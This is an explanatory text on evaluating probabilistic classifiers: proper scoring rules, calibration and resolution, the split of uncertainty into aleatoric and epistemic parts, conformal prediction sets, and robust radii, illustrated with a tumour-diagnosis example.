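A *scoring rule* gives each prediction a penalty once the outcome is known. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) calls a rule *proper* if the expected penalty is lowest when the prediction equals the true probability of the event. The rule is *strictly proper* if every other prediction has a higher expected penalty.

The Brier score, or squared error, is strictly proper. If the true probability is q and the prediction is p, the expected penalty is

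q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on the prediction, and (p − q)² is zero only if p = q. The absolute difference between prediction and outcome is not proper, although it looks just as reasonable. If q is 0.9, its expected value is 0.18 for a prediction of 0.9 but only 0.10 for a prediction of 1, so a developer who used it to choose between classifiers would favor those that exaggerate their confidence.

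The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, is also strictly proper. The error rate is proper but not strictly so, because it depends only on which side of 0.5 the prediction falls.

### Three forecasters

The Brier score combines calibration and resolution. To see how, take the earlier three-part split of the Brier score and merge its last two terms, the grouping loss and the irreducible loss:

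E(S − Y)² = E(S − F)² + E(F − Y)².

Among cases with the same score, the outcome Y has a variance of F(1 − F), so the last term is E[F(1 − F)], or refinement. Since F averages to b over all cases, E[F(1 − F)] = b − E[F²] = b(1 − b) − Var(F). The result is Murphy's decomposition:

Brier score = E(S − F)² − Var(F) + b(1 − b).

The three terms are miscalibration, resolution and base-rate variance. Meteorologists call the last term, b(1 − b), "uncertainty", but it is the same for every forecaster tested on the same cases and does not measure how uncertain any one prediction is.

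Suppose half of all patients are in a high-risk group, where 90% have a disease, and the other half are in a low-risk group, where 10% do. The base rate is 0.5 and the base-rate variance is 0.25. The table compares three forecasters.

| Forecaster | Prediction for high-risk and low-risk group | Spread, E[S(1 − S)] | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
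| B | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| C | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0081 | 0.16 | 0.0981 |

Forecaster C is by far the sharpest but has the same resolution as B, because both separate the two groups equally well. The only effect of C's extra sharpness is a penalty of 0.09² = 0.0081 for exaggeration.

High resolution does not guarantee a good forecast either. A forecaster who mixed up the groups and gave 0.1 to the high-risk patients and 0.9 to the others would have the same sharpness and resolution as B, but a Brier score of 0.73. Pohle makes a similar point with a forecaster who knows the mean of a quantity but reverses its sign. Resolution measures the information in the predictions, even if it can't be used until they are recalibrated.

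The logarithmic score penalizes exaggeration more heavily than the Brier score does. It gives B an average of 0.47 bits and C 0.68. A cautious forecaster who gave 0.75 and 0.25 would get 0.57 bits, better than C, but a Brier score of 0.1125, worse than C. Every strictly proper rule gives the true probabilities the best average score, but two such rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* therefore recommends choosing a rule that suits the decision at hand.

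### What the split is good for

A developer can use the split to decide what kind of repair to attempt. Pohle applied it to predictions of US inflation and economic growth from a survey of professional forecasters. The forecasts for the current quarter were much more accurate than those for the next quarter, and neither set showed signs of miscalibration. The next-quarter forecasts were less accurate because they had lower resolution, so recalibrating them would not have helped.

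Better calibration can come with worse decisions. Chung and colleagues took forecasts of weekly COVID-19 cases in US states, derived the probability that cases would fall, and tried several ways to recalibrate it. One method, which they refitted regularly to all past data, cut the calibration error from 0.060 to 0.041, but it also lowered the average of F² from 0.295 to 0.284 and accuracy from 63% to 61%. They simulated a policymaker who used the probabilities to choose between tight, mild and no restrictions. With this method, the policymaker's total loss rose from 2,119 to 2,196. A different method improved both calibration and resolution, and reduced the loss to 2,050.

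Recalibration can lower resolution because it often merges scores. If a developer puts all of B's predictions into one bin and replaces them with the frequency in that bin, the result is forecaster A. With more bins, the recalibrated scores preserve more of the original resolution, but each bin's frequency is noisier. Sun and colleagues study this trade-off for bins with equal numbers of cases. Under their assumptions, the best number of bins grows roughly with the cube root of the number of cases, so it about doubles when there is eight times as much data.

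Binning also causes problems when researchers estimate the split. Murphy's decomposition is exact if a forecaster uses only a few distinct values, as A, B and C do, but when continuous scores are grouped into bins, the parts no longer add up exactly. Dimitriadis and colleagues also got drastically different calibration plots from the same 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, the capital of Niger, when they used 9, 10 and 11 bins.

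One method chooses the bins automatically. It sorts the cases by predicted probability and merges neighbouring groups wherever the observed frequency drops as the predicted probability rises, until no such drops remain. The observed frequency in each final group becomes the recalibrated probability of its members. In one set of rain forecasts, every prediction between 9/52 and 20/52 became 0.125.

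The method then computes average scores for the original predictions, the recalibrated predictions, and a constant forecast of the base rate. Miscalibration is the original score minus the recalibrated one, and resolution is the base-rate score minus the recalibrated one. Under any proper scoring rule, the original score equals miscalibration minus resolution plus the base-rate score. However, the method assumes that a higher predicted probability never means a lower frequency. For the forecaster who mixed up the two groups, it would merge everyone into one group, and resolution would be zero.

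### Decompositions from 2026

Resolution has no fixed maximum, because it depends on how informative the features are. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026) make this dependence explicit for any proper scoring rule and any number of classes in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty*. They trace how much information is lost at each step from the patient to the score.

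In one of their examples, with the same two groups, forecaster A is perfectly calibrated but ignores the difference between the groups, so it has a grouping loss of 0.16. For forecaster B, all of that 0.16 is resolution instead. In general, with the Brier score, resolution and grouping loss add up to the variance of the true class probabilities. A classifier's resolution is therefore low either because the features contain little information about the class or because the classifier fails to use the information they contain.

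Charpentier and Fernandes Machado also divide the uncertainty that remains after the features are known into two parts. Suppose a blood test that the classifier doesn't use would show that some high-risk patients certainly have the disease and others have only an even chance. Part of the uncertainty in that group comes from the missing test, and the rest would remain even if the classifier used it. Reducing the uncertainty left by the features requires better features, not just a different score, which is the remedy for grouping loss.

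Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, write Murphy's decomposition in matrix form for classifiers with many labels, with a separate miscalibration, resolution and base-rate variance for each label. They prove that the Brier score is the same whether it is averaged by label, by case or over all entries at once, which is not true of measures such as precision.

They also show that each label's Brier score depends on how common the label is, which makes scores from different populations hard to compare. For a disease that affects 1% of patients, a forecaster who always gives 0.01 has no resolution but gets a Brier score of 0.0099, far lower than B's 0.09. Prati and Johari therefore consider the average squared error separately for cases with and without the label. Neither figure changes if only the base rate changes.

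### Maximising sharpness subject to calibration

Gneiting and colleagues recommend looking for the sharpest predictions among those that are calibrated. They were responding to a weakness in a standard test of calibration. The test checks where outcomes fall within the predicted distributions. A tenth of outcomes should fall in the lowest tenth of their distributions, another tenth in the next, and so on.

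In their simulation, each round starts with a number μ drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The outcome comes from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster knows μ and predicts that distribution. A "climatological" forecaster ignores μ and always predicts the long-run distribution, with mean 0 and variance 2. Over 10,000 rounds both appeared to pass the test, as did two other forecasters whose individual predictions were biased. Sharpness distinguishes the ideal forecaster from the climatological one, because the ideal forecaster's predictions have a smaller variance (1 rather than 2).

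Gneiting and colleagues conjectured that maximising sharpness subject to calibration is equivalent to finding the ideal forecast. They deliberately stated this "sharpness principle" loosely because they did not know how strong the calibration had to be. A weaker version is that no sufficiently calibrated forecaster is sharper on average than the ideal one.

*On a Conjectured Sharpness Principle for Probabilistic Forecasting with Calibration* (Pal, 2009) gave a proof of the weaker version for forecasters who pass the test above. Pohle reports that the proof is wrong, and an example shows why. Suppose the outcome is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1 on odd days and anywhere from −10 to 10 on even days. On odd days, a forecaster predicts an even spread from −2 to 2, twice the true width. On even days, the forecaster puts half the probability almost exactly at 0 and spreads the other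 half evenly from −10 to 10.

The odd-day outcomes all fall in the middle half of the predicted distribution, and almost all the even-day outcomes fall in the outer quarters. Together they are evenly spread, so the forecaster passes. But the predictions have an average variance of 9.0, compared with 16.8 for the true distributions, so the forecaster is sharper than the ideal one. Pal's proof assumes that an outcome's position within the predicted distribution is unrelated to which forecast it belongs to, but here the position almost always shows whether the day is odd or even.

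Tsyplakov (2011), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts*, identified a form of calibration that is strong enough, which for classifiers is joint calibration. With two classes, joint calibration means that S = F, so miscalibration is zero and the Brier score equals E[F(1 − F)], which is the same as E[S(1 − S)]. The sharpest calibrated forecaster therefore has the best Brier score among calibrated forecasters. Since the true class probabilities have the best expected score of all, no calibrated forecaster who uses the same features can be sharper on average than one who returns them.

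The two meanings of "sharpness" also coincide in this case, as Pohle points out. For a calibrated forecaster,

Var(F) = b(1 − b) − E[S(1 − S)].

This gives 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 for A and 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16 for B, as in the table. For C it would give 0.2401, well above the true resolution of 0.16, because C is not calibrated. Calculating resolution from the predictions alone will overestimate it for every overconfident classifier.

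### When calibration fails

Real classifiers are rarely calibrated perfectly, and the principle is a poor guide to those that are not. A hospital that had to choose between A and C and followed the principle strictly would choose A, because only A is calibrated, even though C has the better Brier score (0.0981, compared with 0.25 for A).

Pohle describes a more realistic version of this choice. In the simulation with μ, suppose a forecaster has only a noisy measurement of μ and must predict the outcome. Always predicting 0 is calibrated and has an average squared error of 2. Using the measurement itself as the prediction is not calibrated, because extreme readings are usually partly noise. It lowers the error to 1.5 if the noise has a variance of 0.5, but raises it to 3 if the variance is 2. Shrinking the measurement towards 0 by the right amount restores calibration and lowers the two errors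 to 1.33 and 1.67, but requires knowing how noisy the measurement is.

Pohle proposes instead to reduce miscalibration and increase resolution together, which is the same as minimising a proper score. This nearly restates Murphy's decomposition, but it applies to any forecaster. Tsyplakov also concludes that a proper score already balances the two goals, and values the principle mainly for what it shows about good forecasts.

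Sharpness is still useful when there are many classes, because researchers can always measure it, while resolution is as hard to check as joint calibration. If two classifiers seem about equally well calibrated, the sharper one is a sensible choice. Without calibration, the sharper one may be better or worse. In the example with two groups, making the high-risk prediction more extreme improves the Brier score until the prediction reaches 0.9, and then makes the score worse.

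### One sharp prediction

Every proper scoring rule has a matching measure of sharpness for a single prediction, which is the penalty you would expect if the predicted probabilities were correct. For the woman with a predicted probability of malignancy of 0.9, the expected penalty is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 under the Brier score. Under the logarithmic score it is the Shannon entropy, about 0.47 bits, and under the error rate it is 1 minus the confidence, or 0.1.

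With two classes, these measures always rank predictions in the same order, but with three they can disagree. For example, one prediction might give benign, borderline and malignant probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and another might give them 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The second is sharper by confidence, but it is less sharp by entropy (1.37 bits against 1 bit) because it leaves all three classes possible.

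Researchers also use confidence and entropy, calculated in the same way, as simple measures of uncertainty. The woman's prediction, 0.9 and 0.1, has an entropy of 0.47 bits, which describes how sharp it is whether or not those numbers are right. Treating the 0.47 bits as the uncertainty about her tumour assumes that they are right. Resolution has no equivalent for a single patient, because it is a variance across patients with different scores.

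Developers can make predictions as sharp as they like without any new information. *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (Gruber and Buettner, 2022) describes temperature scaling, a common way to recalibrate neural networks by dividing the raw outputs by a single number before converting them to probabilities. With two classes, dividing by 0.5 squares the odds, so a prediction of 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) becomes about 0.988 (81 to 1). This would make forecaster B very close to forecaster C, with the same predicted classes and the same mistakes.

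A sharp prediction can therefore be wrong by chance, even if its probability is right, or because the case is unlike the training data. It can also be exaggerated, like forecaster C's 0.99, which is wrong for ten patients in 100 instead of one. The woman's sharpness score would be 0.09 in all three situations. Only outcomes from other patients, or a closer look at the classifier and its training data, could help her doctor tell them apart.

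## How is the uncertainty of one prediction measured?

The entropy of the woman's prediction, 0.47 bits, does not separate aleatoric uncertainty from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the true class probabilities.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with a weather forecaster. She can be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or her best guess from very little data can be 20%. The 50% forecast has the higher entropy (1 bit against 0.72), even though she is surer of that probability.

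### Measures from one predicted distribution

Three common measures need only the predicted distribution. They are also measures of sharpness, read in the opposite direction.

- *One minus the confidence* is 1 − max pₖ, where pₖ is the predicted probability of class k.
- The *margin* is the highest probability minus the second highest. A small margin means high uncertainty.
- *Entropy* is −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ. It runs from 0 bits for a certain prediction to log₂ K bits for an even split among K classes.

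The woman's prediction has a margin of 0.8. With three classes, the margin can conflict with both confidence and entropy. A prediction of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 has a margin of 0, so by that measure it is more uncertain than a prediction of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, which has a margin of 0.1. But the first prediction is less uncertain by the other two measures, because it has higher confidence (0.5 against 0.4) and lower entropy (1 bit against 1.57).

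Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that the choice need not be arbitrary. You start from the decision and its losses, and define uncertainty as the loss you expect from the best available action:

h(p) = minimum over actions a of E[loss(a, Y)], where Y follows p.

If the action is to announce a probability and the loss is the logarithmic score, h(p) is entropy. A doctor deciding on a referral has different losses. Suppose missing a cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary referral, which gives the referral threshold of 0.1. If p is the probability of malignancy, the expected loss is 9p without a referral and 1 − p with one, so h(p) is the smaller of the two. It peaks at 0.9 when p is 0.1, and falls to 0.5 when p is 0.5 and to 0.1 when p is 0.9. Entropy is 0.47 bits both when p is 0.1 and when it is 0.9, although the doctor's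 expected loss is nine times as high in the first case.

### Splitting uncertainty with an ensemble

To estimate epistemic uncertainty, researchers usually collect several predicted distributions for the same instance. The standard source is an *ensemble*, a group of networks that learn from the same data but start from different random values. Training takes a lot of computation, so most ensembles have only five to ten members, according to *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022). *Monte Carlo dropout*, a substitute that takes less computation, runs one network many times and randomly switches off some of its units on each run.

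The usual calculation has three steps:

1. Average the models' predicted distributions and take the entropy of the average. This is the total uncertainty.
2. Take the entropy of each model's own distribution and average these entropies. This is the aleatoric part.
3. Subtract the aleatoric part from the total. The difference is the epistemic part.

With M models whose predicted distributions are p₁ to p_M and average to p̄, the epistemic part is

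H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(pₘ).

If you knew which model was right, your uncertainty would be just that model's entropy, so the average of the models' entropies estimates the aleatoric uncertainty. The rest of the total uncertainty is the *mutual information* between the class and the model, which is how many bits you would expect to learn about the class by finding out which model is right. It is never negative, and is zero only if all the models agree.

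The table applies this to four ensembles of two models each.

| Probability of class A from each model | Average | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 0.8 and 1 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.11 |

In the top row, both models give each class a probability of 50%. In the row below, one model gives class A 100% and the other gives class B 100%. The average is 50/50 in both rows, with one bit of uncertainty, but the two cases call for different responses. If both models give 50/50, the doctor needs another test. If they contradict each other, at least one of them is badly wrong, and more training data might show which.

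Other measures can replace entropy. Gruber (2025), in *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores*, derives a decomposition of this kind for every strictly proper score. With two classes and the Brier score, p(1 − p) replaces entropy, and the epistemic part becomes the variance of the models' predictions. For the models that return 0.8 and 1, the total of 0.09 splits into an aleatoric part of 0.08 and an epistemic part of 0.01.

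### Far from the training data

The split only measures disagreement between models, so it fails when they all make the same mistake. Suppose two simple models predict malignancy from tumour diameter alone, and their training data run from 20 to 100 millimetres. The log-odds of malignancy are zero at 60 millimetres in both models, and rise by 0.05 per millimetre in one and 0.06 in the other. At 70 millimetres the models give probabilities of 0.62 and 0.65, which are suitably far from certainty. At 300 millimetres both give more than 0.99999. Total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are then all below 0.001 bits, even if tumours of that size are usually benign.

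Neural networks can also give low uncertainty to inputs unlike their training data. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) shows a network trained to read handwritten digits and then given pictures of clothing. Even with Monte Carlo dropout, some of the clothes got very low entropy, while some ordinary digits got high entropy.

*Position* points out that even when the models do disagree, the epistemic part can't exceed the logarithm of the number of models, which is 2.32 bits for five models. By comparison, an even split over ImageNet's 1,000 classes has an entropy of almost 10 bits. Once five models disagree completely, an even stranger image can't raise the epistemic part any further.

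The same paper tested a five-model ensemble trained to classify small photographs of animals and vehicles. A fifth of the test images were photographs of house numbers, for which every available class was wrong. The house numbers tended to have high total entropy, but their epistemic uncertainty was not systematically higher than that of the animal and vehicle photographs. A hospital that rejected every high-entropy case would therefore catch many unfamiliar cases but also reject many valid ones.

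*Position* therefore proposes a third kind of uncertainty, *domain uncertainty*, which depends on how common the features are in the training data. This would flag the 300-millimetre tumour, but judging how common the features are is difficult for images. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested a method that measures how far an image's internal representation in the network lies from those of the training images. It was the best of 18 methods at spotting blurred and otherwise corrupted images at one level of severity, but it was also the only one trained on such images at that level. Its advantage disappeared at the next level.

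### Conflict and ignorance

Wimmer and colleagues object to the split even in theory. Suppose a classifier knows nothing about a patient and gives equal weight to every possible probability of malignancy from 0 to 1. All of its uncertainty ought to count as epistemic. But the entropies of those possible probabilities average 0.72 bits, so the formula counts 0.72 bits as aleatoric and only 0.28 as epistemic.

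Now suppose that only two probabilities remain possible for another classifier, exactly 0 and exactly 1. This classifier seems to have less uncertainty because every value in between has been ruled out, yet its epistemic uncertainty is 1 bit, the maximum. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance.

They also question whether the two parts should add up to the total. A learner with no data should have maximum total and epistemic uncertainty. If both are on the same scale and the parts add up, the aleatoric part must be zero, however random the outcomes really are. The underlying problem is that a learner can't determine the aleatoric uncertainty without the true class probabilities.

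In their experiments, they trained image classifiers on between 1% and 100% of the available data. The noise in the images was the same throughout, so they expected the aleatoric estimate to rise toward its correct value as the training data increased. In three of four cases it started high and fell, which suggests that the formula had counted epistemic uncertainty as noise.

There is a good reply to the example with two options. Learning the probability would settle the diagnosis if it is known to be either 0 or 1, but would usually leave some doubt if it could be anything from 0 to 1. Someone who wants to predict this patient's diagnosis could reasonably want a measure that reflects this difference, and mutual information does. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, regard both positions as well founded. The belief in "0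 or 1" has maximal epistemic uncertainty if the term means disagreement, and close to none if it means the number of models that are still possible. The dispute is therefore partly about a word, but it matters in practice because low mutual information is no evidence that a classifier has seen enough data.

Other formulas fix some of these defects. Wimmer and colleagues note that an even spread of belief from 0.3 to 0.7 gets 0.04 bits of epistemic uncertainty, while an equally wide spread from 0.45 to 0.85 gets 0.08. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) treats each class separately and offers variance as an alternative to entropy. The variance is 0.013 for both spreads, but it is 0.083 for complete ignorance and 0.25 for "0 or 1", so it still scores conflict higher than ignorance.

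### Are two kinds enough?

Many authors define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. Kirchhof and colleagues show that this definition doesn't clearly separate it from aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose the risk of cancer rises along a curve, and the classifier can only draw straight lines. Some error will remain after any amount of data, so by this definition it is aleatoric, but it is also epistemic because a more flexible classifier would remove it. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Why machine learning models fail to fully capture epistemic uncertainty*, classify this error, which statisticians call model bias, as epistemic and argue that current methods miss it. To address this, they propose a more detailed list of the sources of epistemic uncertainty.

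The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on whether the classifier can be given more measurements. With a fixed set of six features, the remaining uncertainty about the woman is aleatoric. If her doctor can order a seventh measurement, it can remove some of that uncertainty, and that part could fairly be called epistemic until the doctor decides to stop testing. Kirchhof and colleagues make this argument about chatbots that can ask follow-up questions. They would keep both words as rough labels, but want authors to say exactly what they mean by them and which task the estimate is for.

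*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a formal proof of the problem. In a medical version of its example, a rare type of tumour is either always malignant or always benign, with equal odds, and no patient in the training data had it. For a patient who does have it, the mutual information is 1 bit, and all of the uncertainty is epistemic. A million more records of patients without this type of tumour would leave it at exactly 1 bit, while a single diagnosed case would remove it. So this uncertainty is epistemic by the standard measure but not by the standard definition, if "more data" in that definition means more of the same data.

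One defence is that some data could, in principle, reduce epistemic uncertainty. Young accepts this but replies that one must then say which data. The proposal is to distinguish uncertainty that more of the same data would reduce from uncertainty that only different data would reduce. This seems right to me in practice, since a hospital needs to know whether to wait for more of its usual patients or seek out unusual ones.

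Young also shows that training can remove the disagreement that ensembles depend on. Suppose the rare type is malignant in either 10% or 90% of patients, so the correct epistemic uncertainty is 0.53 bits. Young trained ensembles of eight small networks across many simulated worlds of both kinds. Their disagreement fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits at the end, because the best single prediction is 50% and every network converged on it. For ordinary ensembles, which learn from one data set, Young analyses linear models with more parameters than cases. The disagreement between these models depends on their random starting values. Doubling the spread of those values quadruples the variance of the predictions, even though the evidence is the same.

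Bickford Smith and colleagues think that the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" can't cover everything researchers want from them. Researchers use "aleatoric" for three different quantities: the randomness in the data, the entropy that a model would still have after infinite data, and the average entropy of the models in an ensemble. The ensemble average is at best an estimate of the other two, and with little data it can be far off, even in very simple simulations where the model is correct. The epistemic term is still useful for choosing which cases to label next, and in their experiments it worked better than total entropy. They suggest that this term predicts how much a model will learn from the next case much better than how much it will learn in the long run.

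Hüllermeier and Waegeman defend the distinction but concede that its value depends on the options available. The source of the uncertainty matters when someone can wait, collect data or ask an expert before deciding, but it may not matter if they have to decide now.

### Can methods keep the two apart?

Mucsányi and colleagues tested whether estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty differ in practice. For each of 12 methods that produce both estimates, they ranked the ImageNet test images by each estimate. The rank correlations, where 1 means an identical order, were between 0.78 and 0.99. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data, but they estimated that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. They separated the two estimates much better by taking them from different methods. The correlation between the distance-based method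 for unfamiliar images and the entropy of an ordinary network was only 0.15.

The latest evidence is more favourable to the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, kept the features from 13 real data sets and simulated the outcomes, so they could calculate the correct uncertainties. The correct aleatoric and epistemic values had an average correlation of 0.42. For ordinary neural-network ensembles, the correlation between the two estimates was 0.36, so the ensembles did not mix the two up more than the correct values already overlap. For one of the 17 methods, the correlation between the estimates was 1.00.

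This result depends on defining epistemic uncertainty as the spread of plausible answers given the data. Wizgall and colleagues prefer a definition that adds the classifier's systematic error, and by that definition most methods entangled the two kinds of uncertainty. Every method tracked the spread better than it tracked this broader quantity, which is consistent with Jiménez and colleagues' criticism about model bias. The methods in these experiments predicted numerical quantities, so the findings don't overturn the ImageNet result for classifiers.

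*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) reports a successful separation of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty in models that first predict human-readable concepts and then derive the class from them. Epistemic uncertainty, which these models estimate from disagreement within an ensemble, was related to prediction errors. Aleatoric uncertainty, which they learn separately, was nearly the same for right and wrong predictions but correlated with disagreement among human annotators. This correlation appeared only where the data included labels from several annotators. Separation therefore seems achievable when developers build a different estimator for each kind of uncertainty, and much less so when they derive both from one formula.

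### A set of classes instead of a number

*Conformal prediction* expresses uncertainty as a set of classes. A large set means that the classifier could not exclude much. The method works with any classifier and needs some labelled cases that played no part in training. A simple version with 99 such cases and a target of 90% goes as follows:

1. For each of the 99 cases, compute 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the actual class.
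2. Sort these scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.75.
3. For a new patient, include every class whose score is at most 0.75, which means every class with a probability of at least 0.25.

A patient with probabilities of 0.6 for benign, 0.3 for borderline and 0.1 for malignant gets the set {benign, borderline}. If a new patient comes from the same population as the 99 others, her set has at least a 90% chance of containing her actual class. This is because her score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The guarantee holds even if the classifier's probabilities are badly wrong, although the sets then tend to be large.

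The 90% is an average over all patients and may not hold for those whose sets are a given size. Suppose half of all patients get a set with all three classes, which is always right, and the other half get a single class, which is right 80% of the time. The average is 90%, but the patients whose sets look most certain face a 20% risk of error rather than 10%.

Simeone explains that if the 90% guarantee held for each patient separately, a cautious doctor could choose the action with the best worst-case result over the classes in the set. The patient would then have at least a 90% chance of a result no worse than that worst case. Conformal prediction guarantees 90% only on average across patients, so the same reasoning works on average but may fail for an individual patient.

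A conformal set does not correct a confident error far from the training data either. The 300-millimetre tumour would get the set {malignant}, because both simple models give that class nearly all the probability. A conformal set also does not account for how serious each mistake would be. In the example above, the set leaves out "malignant", although a probability of 0.1 is enough to justify a referral.

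### No true value to compare with

No one can check the woman's 0.47 bits against a better measurement, as they could check a thermometer against a better thermometer. Her record will eventually contain one diagnosis, which is compatible with almost any level of uncertainty. Researchers therefore use substitute measures, calculated over many cases, to judge uncertainty estimates.

Disagreement among annotators is one substitute for aleatoric uncertainty. Mucsányi and colleagues compared the estimated uncertainty of ImageNet images with the entropy of the labels that several annotators had given each image. Most methods had rank correlations between 0.37 and 0.46. However, disagreement shows how ambiguous an image looks to people, and annotators can all agree on a wrong label.

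Estimates of epistemic uncertainty are usually tested indirectly, by how well they detect unfamiliar data. Wizgall and colleagues trained their methods on white wines and used the epistemic estimates to pick out red ones. Several methods gave a random red wine a higher uncertainty than a random white one about 98% of the time. When they compared only red and white wines that were equally far from the training data, the best figure fell to 67%. The two methods that had best recovered the correct uncertainty scored 53% and 55%, close to guessing. A method can therefore estimate epistemic uncertainty well and still do badly on this test.

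Researchers also check whether wrong predictions have higher uncertainty than correct ones, or compute proper scores and calibration errors. Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, ask whether such metrics favour the classifiers that lead to better decisions. They consider a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient. An unnecessary treatment has a loss of c, a missed disease has a loss of 1 − c, and the doctor treats if the predicted probability of disease is above c. A metric is *decision-aligned* if it ranks classifiers by their average loss under some fixed weighting of the possible values of c.

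The Brier score passes, with equal weight on every c. To see why, take a patient who has the disease and a predicted probability of f. The doctor misses the disease whenever c is at least f. With a constant weight of 2, the cost adds up to

∫ 2(1 − c) dc from f to 1 = (1 − f)²,

which is exactly the patient's Brier score. The logarithmic score also passes, but its weight is 1/(c(1 − c)), which grows without limit as c approaches 0 or 1. Accuracy puts all its weight on c = 0.5, where both mistakes are equally bad. The expected calibration error fails, as does the test of whether errors have higher uncertainty. Costs add up patient by patient, whereas in these two metrics the effect of changing one prediction depends on all the others.

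A score can pass this test and still weight errors in a way that doesn't suit the decision. Suppose that 20% of a group of patients have cancer. If a missed cancer counts as a loss of 0.9 and an unnecessary referral as 0.1, the right threshold for referral is 0.1. One classifier gives every patient a probability of 0.05 and another gives every patient 0.4. The first gets the better Brier score because it is off by 0.15 instead of 0.2. But a doctor who relies on it refers nobody, for an average loss of 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, while a doctor who relies on the second refers everyone, for an average loss of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08.

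Schneider and colleagues propose that developers choose how to weight the thresholds, for example by giving more weight to low ones when missing a disease is worse than a false alarm. In their experiments and case studies, the resulting metrics consistently agreed with the actual value of the decisions, while conventional metrics did not. The metrics are reliable only if the weights are well chosen, and they still measure a classifier's performance over many patients. A hospital that already knows its threshold doesn't need weights, since it can add up the harm each classifier's mistakes would have caused among past patients with known diagnoses.

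## How far can the input change before the class changes?

The robust radius is the size of the smallest change to the patient's features that alters the predicted class, whereas the uncertainty measures described so far keep those features fixed. The radius is easiest to calculate for a linear classifier.

### The radius of a linear classifier

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and predicts one class if the total is positive and the other if it is negative. With features x, weights w and constant b, the score is w·x + b. If you change the features by δ, the score changes by w·δ. Among changes of a given length, the one that points along w moves the score most, by ‖w‖ × ‖δ‖, where ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The shortest change that brings the score to zero therefore has length

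radius = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖.

Suppose a tumour classifier uses only diameter and CA125, both measured in standard deviations, with weights 3 and 4. Its score is the log-odds of malignancy, so the woman's probability of 0.9 is a score of about 2.2. The weights have length √(9 + 16) = 5, so her radius is 2.2/5 = 0.44. The shortest change that makes her prediction "benign" lowers diameter by 0.26 and CA125 by 0.35.

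Within one linear classifier with two classes, the radius ranks patients in the same order as confidence, because both depend only on the size of the score. But two different classifiers can give the same patient the same confidence and different radii. If a developer halved both weights and adjusted the constant so that the woman's confidence stayed at 0.9, her radius would double to 0.88.

### Bounds from above and below

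The boundary between classes in a neural network bends, so no such formula applies. In a common type of network, a unit is active when its input is positive and passes that input on; otherwise it returns zero. Every pattern of active and inactive units gives a different linear function, and n units can have up to 2ⁿ patterns. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced an early program for checking such networks. It states that verifying even simple properties of them is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network as the networks grow. The program still proved properties of small networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

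For larger networks, researchers settle for bounds on the radius. An *attack* is a search for a small change that alters the class. If it finds one of size 0.8, the radius is at most 0.8. If it finds nothing, the radius could still be tiny, because a better search might succeed. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) recounts that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had seemed to work. A *certificate* is a proof that no change up to some size alters the class. If the same instance also has a certificate for 0.3, its radius is between 0.3 and 0.8.

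Some programs certify a prediction by calculating, layer by layer through the network, the range of values that each unit could take if the input changed by up to the chosen amount. If the final ranges rule out every other class, the program certifies the prediction. If the ranges are too wide to do that, the program splits the problem into cases and recalculates the ranges for each one.

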